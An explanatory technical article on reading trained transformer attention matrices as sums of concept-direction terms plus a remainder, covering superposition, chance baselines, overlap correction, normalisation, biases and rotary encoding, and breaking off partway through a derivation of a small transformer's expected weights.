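# Reading trained transformer weights as sums of concept directions and noise terms, and what this shows about a model

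## Attention matrices, concept directions and the meanings of noise

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. What it does with a text depends on its weights, which are large matrices of numbers. The weights usually start random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. A trained matrix looks like a table of meaningless decimals. One way to make sense of it is to rewrite it as a sum of terms that each correspond to a concept (such as "Italian"), plus a remainder often called noise. Learning theorists do this with small transformers to prove what training produces. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, apply related methods to the weights of real language models.

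### From tokens to attention scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads by multiplying the current vector by one of the layer's matrices, and writes by adding its result to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

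If we ignore normalisation, this design lets us rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So a single coordinate of the stream has no special meaning, and neither does a single entry of a matrix that acts on it. If there is meaning to find, it is in directions, and the analyst has to choose which ones to use.

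Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several, working in parallel, and each head has four matrices: query $W_Q$, key $W_K$, value $W_V$ and output $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ for the position that is receiving information, and a key $W_K x_j$ for every position $j$ that information could come from. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

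$$s_{ij} = (W_K x_j)^\top (W_Q x_i) = x_j^\top \,(W_K^\top W_Q)\, x_i$$

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product $W_K^\top W_Q$, the query-key matrix. Doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ therefore changes no score on any text. (Elhage and colleagues write the factors in the other order, which transposes the matrix but gives the same scores.) Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so they have a slightly different query-key matrix for each distance between tokens.

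The query-key matrix has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but a head works in a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The head can therefore respond to at most that many independent directions in the residual stream, and the rest don't affect its attention scores.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

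Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The head weights what it takes from each position $j$ by the probability $A_{ij}$ and adds the sum, $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$, to the stream at position $i$. The query-key matrix determines where the information comes from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies and in what form.

In the literature, "attention weights" can mean either the trained matrices or the probabilities $A_{ij}$. *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about the trained matrices of a one-layer transformer, but also uses "correct attention weight" for a sum of softmax probabilities. It is safer to keep "attention weights" for the four matrices and to call the probabilities the attention pattern. The pattern is recomputed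 for each text, using weights that are fixed once training ends. Quite different matrices can produce identical patterns, because adding the same constant to all the scores of one position leaves its probabilities unchanged. The pattern therefore doesn't determine the weights.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts are directions grew out of work on word vectors. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the general form. Each concept $c$ has a direction $w_c$, and a vector that expresses several concepts at once is their weighted sum,

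$$x = \sum_c z_c\, w_c ,$$

where $z_c$ is how strongly concept $c$ is present. Interpretability papers mostly say "feature" where learning theorists say "concept", and a concept direction is the same thing as a feature direction.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, give a nice example. They took 300-dimensional word vectors and applied independent component analysis, a method that looks for axes along which the values are as statistically independent as possible. They named each axis after the word with the highest value on it. The vector for "ferrari" has large values on the axes [cars] and [italian], so roughly

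ferrari ≈ [cars] + [italian],

and in the same way "kurosawa" is roughly [film] + [japanese]. The ≈ sign hides the values on the other 298 axes. Are those faint shades of meaning, or nothing at all? The same difficulty comes back with matrices. The large components at least don't look like an accident of one dataset, since separate runs on word vectors for seven languages gave much the same axes, among them first names, plants and meals.

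Large language models have similar structure. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) estimated directions for 957 concepts in Google's Gemma model and found that hierarchically related ones, such as "mammal" and "dog", are orthogonal in a sense they define. In this account, the vector for "dog" is the sum of an animal part, a mammal part at right angles to it, and so on through narrower categories.

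*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong claim is false because language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some represent numbers along a spiral. The weak claim is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Even the evidence for word arithmetic depends on the test. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

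How well a linear readout works also depends on which concepts researchers test for. Lee and colleagues retell the case of a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers tested for "my stone" versus "your stone" instead, which showed that the information was present but the first readouts had used the wrong concepts.

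### Superposition

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely needs more concepts than that. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, it represented more of them, with some overlap.

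Real models seem to be deep in this regime. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that a language model must represent over fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. They measured the output matrices of four families of open models and found that the average squared overlap between token directions shrinks roughly as one over the number of dimensions. At 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore about 0.03. If ten other concepts are active at full strength, with overlaps of random sign, together they disturb a reading by about 0.1, which is tolerable when the concept itself contributes 1.

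*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for a dot product to recover each feature up to a small error. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A suitable non-linear decoder would need only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, but queries and keys are linear readings, so the larger figure applies to attention scores.

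### Projections, outer products and singular vectors

Three pieces of linear algebra do most of the work in reading a matrix.

Projection measures how much of a vector lies along a direction. If $u$ has length 1, the amount of $x$ along $u$ is the dot product $u^\top x$, and the piece of $x$ along $u$ is $(u^\top x)\,u$. Subtracting that piece from $x$ leaves a vector orthogonal to $u$. If $u$ is a concept direction, the dot product also includes a contribution from every other concept in $x$ whose direction is not orthogonal to $u$.

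An outer product $v u^\top$ is the simplest matrix there is, apart from zero. Apply it to a vector and the result is

$$(v u^\top)\,x = (u^\top x)\, v .$$

The term $vu^\top$ reads along $u$ and writes along $v$. With $u$ = [italian] and $v$ = [food], such a term in $W_O W_V$ would take the amount of "Italian" at one position and add that amount of "food" at another. In the query-key matrix, the same kind of term adds $(v^\top x_j)(u^\top x_i)$ to the attention score, so it acts as a matching rule. Suppose a head contains the term 2 · [italian][italian]$^\top$, and two tokens each have an Italian component of 1. The term adds 2 to their score, which multiplies the odds of one attending to the other, relative to an otherwise identical token with no Italian component, by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Decomposing a matrix means finding coefficients like this 2 for a chosen set of directions and seeing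 what remains.

A model can read a concept along one direction and write it along another. Garg and colleagues show that a concept's reading direction has to be nearly orthogonal to the writing directions of the other concepts, but the writing directions may be strongly correlated with each other. "The direction of a concept" can therefore refer to either of two vectors, and a decomposition that uses the wrong one will get the coefficients wrong.

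Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into outer products without asking about concepts at all:

$$M = \sum_r \sigma_r\, p_r q_r^\top$$

The input directions $q_r$ are orthogonal to each other, and so are the output directions $p_r$. The singular values $\sigma_r$, ranked from largest to smallest, measure how strongly the matrix stretches each input direction. The singular value decomposition is the natural thing to compute when nobody has a list of concepts. But it depends only on the matrix, and its directions must be orthogonal even if the model's concept directions are not. A large singular value marks a strong connection, which may be between two recognisable concepts or between two mixtures of many concepts.

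### Five things that go by the name of noise

Whatever directions one picks, something usually remains, and the temptation is to call it noise. The word covers at least five different things:

- Random variation in the data. Bu and colleagues model a word vector as a sum of concept vectors plus Gaussian noise, which stands for ambiguity in language or flaws in the representation. This noise is in the inputs, before any matrix acts on them. To test for its effect, freeze the weights, draw fresh noise and see whether the scores move.
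- Leftover random initialisation. Directions that training hardly touched may still hold traces of their starting values. The direct test compares the final matrix with a saved copy of the initial one. Without a copy, one can compare its singular values with those of a purely random matrix; *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) applies random matrix theory to transformers.
- Variation from the order of batches. Training shows the model its data in small random groups, and another order gives somewhat different weights. The test is to retrain from the same starting point with the data in another order.
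- Memorised training examples. The weights can store details of particular texts that have nothing to do with any general concept. Such a term should help on the training examples and not on fresh ones from the same source.
- Overlap between concepts. When directions overlap, so do the connections between them, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe the unwanted connections as "essentially noise". (They ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.) Here the test is ablation: remove the connection and check whether the model's loss, its measured prediction error, gets worse.

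A popular shortcut is to train the model twice with different random seeds and call whatever differs noise. This mixes several of the five meanings of noise, because a new seed normally changes both the initialisation and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an open suite of language models, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five sizes, and its standard runs vary both at once. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also compares runs that differ in only one of the two. Data order seemed to matter somewhat more than initialisation, but the paper measured the influence of different kinds of training text, and attention matrices may behave differently.

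Overlap also complicates the comparison. In the toy model of Olah and colleagues, the unwanted connections were independent across two runs with different seeds, so they look just like leftover randomness. Memorised examples can cause the opposite error, since two models trained on the same texts may memorise the same examples and therefore agree.

Averaging over runs has similar limits. Bu and colleagues prove results about the expected weights, which are the weights averaged over the randomness of training. This averaging removes variation from batch order, but the formula for the expected weights still contains terms that the paper describes as memorisation of noise.

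### What one would like to conclude

Suppose the decomposition works, giving a few concept terms with large coefficients and a remainder that passes the relevant tests. Can we conclude that the model has learned these concepts, that it uses them, or that it works by a given mechanism?

These claims are increasingly strong. Lee and colleagues object that the literature conflates the first two, and they define each. A model represents a feature linearly if a linear readout recovers it within a stated error, for a specified model, layer and input distribution. The model uses that representation if changing it produces the corresponding change in the output. A good readout is not evidence of use. Both definitions concern the vectors that flow through a model, whereas a term in a weight matrix describes only how the model would respond to certain vectors. The Italian term above means that the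 head would raise a score if it received vectors for two Italian tokens. Whether such vectors ever reach the head depends on the data and the earlier layers.

Claims about mechanism need still more evidence. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, re-examined the hierarchical geometry that Park and colleagues had found. They derived an approximate version of it from the tendency of words close together in a taxonomy to appear near each other in text. They then found it both in Gemma's output vectors and in word2vec, a method for making word vectors that has no attention heads. Tidy concept directions are real, but they needn't come from a mechanism built for hierarchies.

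In the theoretical work, the first claim is at least easy to state, because the theorist puts the concepts into the data. Bu and colleagues know the true directions before training starts and can follow each one's coefficient. For a language model trained on ordinary text, there is no list of true directions to check against.

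## Writing one matrix as concept terms plus a remainder

Suppose we have a list of $K$ concept directions for a model whose residual stream has $d$ dimensions. We discuss later how to find such a list when the concepts are unknown. We can decompose a $d \times d$ matrix $W$ exactly along these directions with a few lines of algebra.

### Inserting the identity on both sides

Assume for now that the directions $u_1, \dots, u_K$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Add up their projections:

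$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k u_k^\top$$

Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps the part of it that lies along the concepts, and multiplying by $P_\perp = I - P$ keeps everything else. The two add up to the identity matrix $I$. Multiplying $W$ by the identity changes nothing, so we can do it on both sides and expand:

$$W = (P + P_\perp)\,W\,(P + P_\perp) = \underbrace{PWP}_{\text{concept to concept}} + \underbrace{PWP_\perp + P_\perp WP}_{\text{mixed}} + \underbrace{P_\perp WP_\perp}_{\text{remainder}}$$

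The concept-to-concept part is a sum of outer products, one for each ordered pair of concepts:

$$PWP = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} c_{kl}\, u_k u_l^\top, \qquad c_{kl} = u_k^\top W u_l$$

In a query-key matrix, the coefficient $c_{kl}$ is the amount added to the attention score when the token being attended to contains one unit of concept $k$ and the attending token contains one unit of concept $l$. The mixed terms connect a listed concept in one token's vector with the part of the other token's vector that contains no listed concept. The remainder acts only on the parts of the two vectors that contain no listed concept.

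For example, take a three-dimensional stream with [italian] along the first axis, [food] along the second and nothing known about the third. The coefficients are then just the entries of the matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The three concept terms are 2 · [italian][italian]$^\top$, 1 · [food][food]$^\top$ and 0.5 · [italian][food]$^\top$. The third raises the score when a food token attends to an Italian token, but not when an Italian token attends to a food token. The entries 0.1 and 0.3 are mixed terms, and −0.4 is the remainder.

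The two sides of the matrix can use different lists of concept directions. For $W_O W_V$, the list on the right would contain reading directions and the list on the left writing directions. Queries and keys may also need separate lists, which the theorems in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) allow.

Researchers also apply this algebra to the vectors a model computes for a particular text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) writes the residual stream at each of the query and key positions as a sum of features, a constant and an error, then multiplies out to get terms that add up to the attention score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates each feature-pair term into the strengths of the two features in the text and a number that depends only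 on the weights. That number is the $c_{kl}$ above, apart from a constant scale.

### Every matrix has such a decomposition

The sum is exact even if $W$ is filled with random numbers or the concept directions are arbitrary, because the derivation does not depend on training. Any model's matrix, trained or not, can therefore be written as concept terms plus a remainder, so being able to write it this way isn't evidence that the model learned anything. Any such evidence has to come from the sizes of the coefficients.

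A stronger claim is that only the diagonal terms matter, meaning those with $k = l$, which pair a concept with itself. This reduces the number of concept coefficients from $K^2$ to $K$, but it can be false. The theorem of Bu and colleagues has only diagonal terms because of symmetries in the artificial data and the starting weights. There is no such guarantee for a model trained on ordinary text, so the off-diagonal coefficients have to be computed to see whether they are small.

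Off-diagonal terms, which connect two different concepts, often matter. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continued with "Sue". Some of the attention came from a diagonal interaction, with "name of aunt or uncle" features on both the query and key sides. "Mary" features on the query side also interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and this off-diagonal interaction picks out the token the model needs. In a cleaner toy example, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella trained a head to attend when the query token contains one feature and the key token contains a different one. The two features ended up orthogonal, and the trained matrix had one large singular value, which connected them. Its diagonal coefficients must be close to zero, so reading only the diagonal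 would miss what the head had learned.

The singular value decomposition can make any matrix diagonal by using the matrix's own left and right singular vectors as the two lists of directions. A diagonal form is therefore informative only if the analyst chose the directions before looking at the matrix.

### How much would chance give?

To judge the size of the concept terms, we need to know what they would be in a matrix that has nothing to do with the concepts. Let the entries of $W$ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of these entries,

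$$c_{kl} = \sum_{a,b} (u_k)_a\, W_{ab}\, (u_l)_b ,$$

and its variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_a (u_k)_a^2 \sum_b (u_l)_b^2 = \sigma^2$, because both directions have length 1. So a concept coefficient is typically as large as an ordinary entry of the matrix. The squared norm of $W$, the sum of its squared entries, is $d^2\sigma^2$ on average. The $K^2$ concept coefficients contribute $K^2\sigma^2$ of it, and the $K$ diagonal ones contribute $K\sigma^2$.

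The last column below uses the sizes from the simulations of Bu and colleagues, $d = 1000$ and $K = 104$.

| Part of the matrix | Number of coefficients | Expected share of squared norm | Share for $d=1000$, $K=104$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal concept terms | $K$ | $K/d^2$ | 0.01% |
| All concept-to-concept terms | $K^2$ | $K^2/d^2$ | 1.1% |
| Mixed terms | $2K(d-K)$ | $2K(d-K)/d^2$ | 18.6% |
| Remainder | $(d-K)^2$ | $(d-K)^2/d^2$ | 80.3% |

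Without this baseline, it is easy to read too little or too much into the concept block's share of the squared norm. A share of 5% is more than four times what chance would give, even though it looks small. A longer list of concepts always seems to explain more, because doubling $K$ quadruples the block's expected share. With $K = d$, the block contains the whole matrix, whatever the matrix is.

Chance also produces large individual coefficients. With 104 concepts there are 10,816 coefficients, and if the entries are Gaussian, about 29 will exceed three standard deviations and the largest will typically be around four. Even in pure noise, the ten largest will therefore look like strong connections between concepts, and some will probably seem to make sense. The total over all diagonal terms is a steadier measure. Its chance value of 0.0104% has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 percentage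 points, so even a share of 0.015% would be unusual.

The expected shares are the same for any matrix whose left and right singular vectors point in independent random directions, whatever its singular values, so its entries need not be independent. This matters because a query-key matrix has low rank, and training usually leaves it with a few large singular values. A practical control is to keep the trained matrix's singular values, rotate its singular vectors at random and repeat the analysis. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella did something like this for heads in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Before the rotation, a few singular directions accounted for most of the attention to particular tokens. Afterward, this concentration disappeared. When Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly one head reads another's output, they similarly subtract the amount expected for random matrices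 of the same shapes.

Sometimes a random matrix is the wrong comparison. Bu and colleagues start training with the query and key matrices equal to a small multiple of the identity, so every direction has the same diagonal coefficient and all off-diagonal coefficients are zero. Before the model has seen any data, the diagonal concept terms already hold $K/d$ of the squared norm, which is 10.4% in their simulation and a thousand times the random baseline. The trained matrix therefore has to be compared with the initial one. More generally, if the starting weights were saved, decomposing the change from them avoids attributing to training what was already there.

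### Overlapping directions

Concept directions in real models overlap, and projecting onto them one at a time then gives misleading coefficients. Take two directions in the plane, $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the matrix $W = u_1 u_1^\top$. Only concept 1 has a term in this matrix. Yet the formula for $c_{kl}$ gives concept 2 a coefficient of

$$u_2^\top W u_2 = (u_2^\top u_1)(u_1^\top u_2) = 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36 ,$$

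and it gives 0.6 to each of the two pairings of concept 1 with concept 2. These terms don't even add up to $W$. Their sum has 1.85 in the top left corner, where $W$ has 1.

To correct this, put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, and look for a table of coefficients $C$ such that $U C U^\top$ equals the concept part of $W$. Multiplying by $U^\top$ on the left and $U$ on the right gives

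$$U^\top W U = G\,C\,G, \qquad G = U^\top U ,$$

where $G$, the Gram matrix, is the table of dot products between the directions. If $G$ has an inverse, then

$$C = G^{-1}\,(U^\top W U)\,G^{-1} .$$

In the example,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U^\top W U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

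Concept 1 has a coefficient of 1 and everything else is zero, as it should be. The projection onto the concepts becomes $P = U G^{-1} U^\top$, which makes the split into concept, mixed and remainder parts exact again. Shares of the squared norm should be computed from $PWP$ as a whole, because the squared norms of overlapping terms don't generally sum to the squared norm of $PWP$.

Equivalently, the correction replaces each direction $u_k$ with $\tilde u_k$, the $k$-th column of $U G^{-1}$, which is orthogonal to every other concept direction. The corrected coefficient is $\tilde u_k^\top W \tilde u_l$. Here $\tilde u_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $\tilde u_2 = (0, 1.25)$.

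Was the 0.36 simply a mistake? Not entirely. If two tokens each contain one unit of concept 2 and nothing else, this head really does raise their score by 0.36, because $u_2$ leans towards $u_1$. For tokens whose vectors are sums of concepts with strengths $z_k$ (at the position attended to) and $z'_l$ (at the attending position), the score is exactly

$$\sum_{k,l} z_k\, z'_l\; u_k^\top W u_l ,$$

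with the uncorrected numbers. Expansions of attention scores, such as that of Kamath and colleagues, therefore use uncorrected coefficients, and rightly. The uncorrected table describes how the head responds to concepts. The corrected table describes which concept terms one has to add up to get the matrix.

The two tables can also disagree in the opposite direction. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella work out the matrix a head needs if it is to respond to one pair of overlapping features and, as far as possible, to no other. This matrix is the outer product of the corrected directions rather than of the features themselves, and they prove that a head trained on its attention patterns recovers it exactly. With concept 1 on both sides, the matrix in our example would be $\tilde u_1 \tilde u_1^\top$. Its uncorrected coefficients are 1 for concept 1 and 0 for all other pairs, which exactly describes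 what the head does. Its corrected coefficients are 2.44 for concept 1, 0.88 for concept 2 and −1.46 for each cross term, even though concept 2 has no effect on the score. Anyone reporting a coefficient should therefore always state which kind it is, and when directions overlap a lot, it is worth computing both.

### More directions than dimensions

The correction works only if the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. It becomes unreliable well before the directions become dependent. If the cosine between two directions is $\rho$, the correction can multiply an error in $W$ by up to about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ in a diagonal coefficient. That factor is 1.6 at a cosine of 0.6 and 50 at a cosine of 0.99.

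When the directions are linearly dependent, $G$ has no inverse and the coefficients stop being unique. Add a third direction, $u_3 = (0, 1)$, to the example. Now $u_2 = 0.6\,u_1 + 0.8\,u_3$, and the matrix $u_2 u_2^\top$ has two exact descriptions:

$$u_2 u_2^\top = 0.36\,u_1 u_1^\top + 0.48\,(u_1 u_3^\top + u_3 u_1^\top) + 0.64\,u_3 u_3^\top$$

On the left, the head only matches concept 2 with itself. On the right, it uses concepts 1 and 3 but not concept 2. Both sides are the same matrix and produce the same score for every pair of tokens, so no experiment on the head alone could tell them apart.

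The usual way to choose among the exact solutions is to use the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. It gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In this example, that solution replaces the single term for concept 2 with nine terms: 0.25 for concept 2, 0.09 for concept 1, 0.16 for concept 3, and non-zero values for all six cross terms. An analyst who prefers as few terms as possible would choose the single term instead. That may well be the better description, but the choice rests on the analyst's preference, because both solutions reproduce the matrix exactly.

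Superposition makes this the normal situation in language models. It also arises with directions that are fully known, such as the vectors of vocabulary tokens. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) reads weights by projecting them onto these token vectors. It considers the pseudoinverse but uses the uncorrected projection, because readers look only at the highest-ranked tokens and the pseudoinverse may give a list that is harder to interpret. The paper argues that token vectors are spread evenly enough over the space to make the simpler method a reasonable compromise. The problem does not arise when there are fewer concepts than dimensions and the directions are clearly distinct. Otherwise, a table of corrected coefficients should include the rule used to select them.

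### Preparing the matrices of a real model

The matrices stored in a model file usually need some processing before one can decompose them. For attention scores, the matrix to decompose is the query-key matrix $W_K^\top W_Q$, not the query matrix alone. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $R$ and $W_K$ by the transposed inverse of $R$ leaves every score unchanged, so a coefficient computed from $W_Q$ alone could take almost any value.

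There is no need to build the full $d \times d$ product. Send each direction through both small matrices and take dot products:

$$c_{kl} = (W_K u_k)^\top (W_Q u_l)$$

Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such matrices in factored form for speed, but this needs care. Their own code reordered the factors inside a matrix norm, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for norms. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads than the original.

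#### Normalisation

Most models normalise the residual stream vector before a head reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. All of these steps except the division are the same for every token, so Elhage and colleagues fold them into the weights. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of gains and $S$ is the matrix that subtracts the average, the folded query matrix is $W_Q D S$, and the key matrix changes in the same way.

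Leaving out the gain can lead to a very different reading of the matrix. Suppose the concept directions are the orthogonal vectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the gain is 3 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, and the query-key matrix is the identity, ignoring the subtraction of the average. The raw matrix has diagonal coefficients of 1 and off-diagonal coefficients of 0. After folding in the gain, the diagonal coefficients are 5 and the off-diagonal ones are 4. The matrix is then mostly one rule that responds to either concept, rather than the two separate matching rules that the raw coefficients suggest.

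The division by the standard deviation stays outside the matrix because it differs for each token. For a given pair of tokens, it scales all the concept terms by the same positive factor, so it can't change their signs or relative sizes. It can still change which token gets the most attention, because it scales different keys by different amounts.

#### Biases

Many models add a constant vector to each query and each key. With $b_Q$ and $b_K$ for these biases, the score becomes

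$$x_j^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_i \;+\; x_j^\top W_K^\top b_Q \;+\; b_K^\top W_Q\, x_i \;+\; b_K^\top b_Q .$$

The last two terms are the same for every position $j$ that the token could attend to, so softmax cancels them. The key bias therefore has no effect on the attention pattern. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) proves this and tests pretrained language models by setting their biases to 0, 1, 10 or random values. The models were very sensitive to the query bias.

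The query bias appears in the term $x_j^\top W_K^\top b_Q$, which raises or lowers a token's score regardless of which token is attending to it. A decomposition of $W_K^\top W_Q$ alone misses these preferences. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found heads in which a constant term on the query side interacted with features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. The simplest fix is to add a coordinate that always equals 1 to the normalised vector and append each bias to its matrix as an extra column, so that the constant can be treated as another concept.

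#### Rotary position encoding

Rotary encoding, the rotation of queries and keys by position, works on pairs of the head's internal dimensions. At position $i$ the model rotates each pair by $i$ times a fixed angle, using a different angle for each pair. Write $R_i$ for the whole rotation. The score is

$$(R_j W_K x_j)^\top (R_i W_Q x_i) = x_j^\top\, W_K^\top R_{i-j} W_Q\, x_i ,$$

because rotating forward by $i$ steps and back by $j$ steps leaves a rotation by $i - j$ steps. The matrix in the middle depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the head has a separate query-key matrix for each distance. The plain product $W_K^\top W_Q$ is the one for distance zero, which describes only how a token attends to itself.

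A concept term's coefficient can change a lot with distance. Suppose the coefficient is 2 at distance zero and comes entirely from a pair of dimensions that turns by one radian per token. It is then 1.08 at distance 1, −0.83 at distance 2 and −1.98 at distance 3, so the term raises the head's attention score for a match on the same token and lowers it for a match three tokens away. If the pair turned by only a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, the coefficient would still be 1.99 at distance 1,000. A single number is therefore a fair summary only when the pair turns slowly, and it is best to compute the coefficient at several distances.

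Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep one matrix per head by moving the rotation into the token vectors. They replace $x_i$ with $W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q x_i$, where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, and treat the keys and biases similarly. This gives exactly the right scores as long as $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have full rank, and they confirm that these matrices are numerically well-behaved in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. One then has to compute the singular value decomposition only once per head. Concept terms still depend on position, however, because the direction that stands for "Italian" in the transformed vectors changes from one position to the next.

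## Deriving the expected weights of a small transformer

Decomposing a trained matrix gives its coefficients but doesn't explain their values. For a small transformer trained on artificial data, one can derive those values from the training process. Bu and colleagues do this for a model that classifies words using the examples in its prompt. Their result is the sum of purely diagonal concept terms mentioned earlier, which is simple enough to work through with numbers.

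### The task

A model given the prompt "dog: animal, oak: plant, fern: plant, wolf: animal, cat: ?" is doing in-context learning if it answers "animal" by comparing "cat" with the examples. It picks up the task from the prompt without any change to its weights.

In the paper's data, every relevant concept has two opposite sides. One of the paper's illustrations is the category of an organism, with animals on one side and plants on the other. The feature vectors of the two sides, $\mu_k^+$ and $\mu_k^-$, have the same length and a positive dot product, so they overlap. Half their sum and half their difference do not:

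$$a_k = \tfrac12(\mu_k^+ + \mu_k^-), \qquad b_k = \tfrac12(\mu_k^+ - \mu_k^-), \qquad \mu_k^\pm = a_k \pm b_k$$

The shared part $a_k$ is what animals and plants have in common, and the contrast part $b_k$ is how they differ. These parts are orthogonal because the two sides have equal length. Vectors for different concepts are orthogonal by assumption, so all the directions in the problem are mutually orthogonal and no correction for overlap is needed.

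There are also irrelevant concepts, with vectors $\nu_r$, that have no label. A word vector is the sum of the vectors of everything the word expresses, plus Gaussian noise. A label vector has the same structure, with its own shared part $c_k$, contrast part $d_k$ and noise.

All the words in a prompt express one concept, and each example falls on the positive or negative side with equal probability. Each of the other feature vectors is present in a word with probability $1/K$, where $K$ is the total number of feature vectors, so a word has about one extra feature on average. This lets the same word appear in different tasks. For example, "dog" could count as an animal in one prompt and as a pet in another.

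### The model and what training can change

The input has one column for each example, with the word vector above the label vector. The last column holds the query word, with zeros in place of its label. A single attention head compares the query with the examples and takes a weighted average of their contents. A hidden layer of $m$ neurons then processes this average, and the sign of the output is the answer.

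Training changes only three matrices: the parts of the query and key matrices that act on words, and the matrix that feeds the hidden layer. (The paper calls the last one $W_O$, but it is not the output matrix of an attention head.) The value matrix stays fixed and copies each label unchanged. The output signs of the neurons are random and also stay fixed, and all other entries are zero.

In this design, attention scores can depend only on words, and the head can pass on only labels. The query word can therefore influence the answer only through the attention pattern. For the model to do well, the head has to attend to the examples on the same side as the query, and the hidden layer has to read their label.

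The query and key matrices start as $\sigma_0$ times the identity, and the hidden layer starts with small random weights. At each step $t$, training draws a fresh batch of prompts and reduces the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared size of the weights pulls them all towards zero. The step size is $\eta_t = 2/(\lambda(\gamma + t))$, where a large $\gamma$ keeps the steps small.

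### Lemma 1: one coefficient per direction

Bu and colleagues insert the identity matrix, written as a sum of projections, just as in the general decomposition. Lemma 1 then gives the expected query matrix after $t$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_Q^{(t)}] = \sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)}\frac{a_k a_k^\top}{\|a_k\|^4} + \sum_k \beta_k^{(t)}\frac{b_k b_k^\top}{\|b_k\|^4} + \sum_r \tau_r^{(t)}\frac{\nu_r \nu_r^\top}{\|\nu_r\|^4} + \sum_j \rho_j^{(t)}\, n_j n_j^\top$$

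The $n_j$ are unit vectors orthogonal to every feature vector. The expected key matrix has the same form and the same coefficients.

The authors give each kind of coefficient a meaning:

- $\alpha_k$ is concept learning, the extent to which the matrix picks up what the two sides of concept $k$ share.
- $\beta_k$ is the learning of label meaning within a concept, the extent to which the matrix picks up the difference between the sides.
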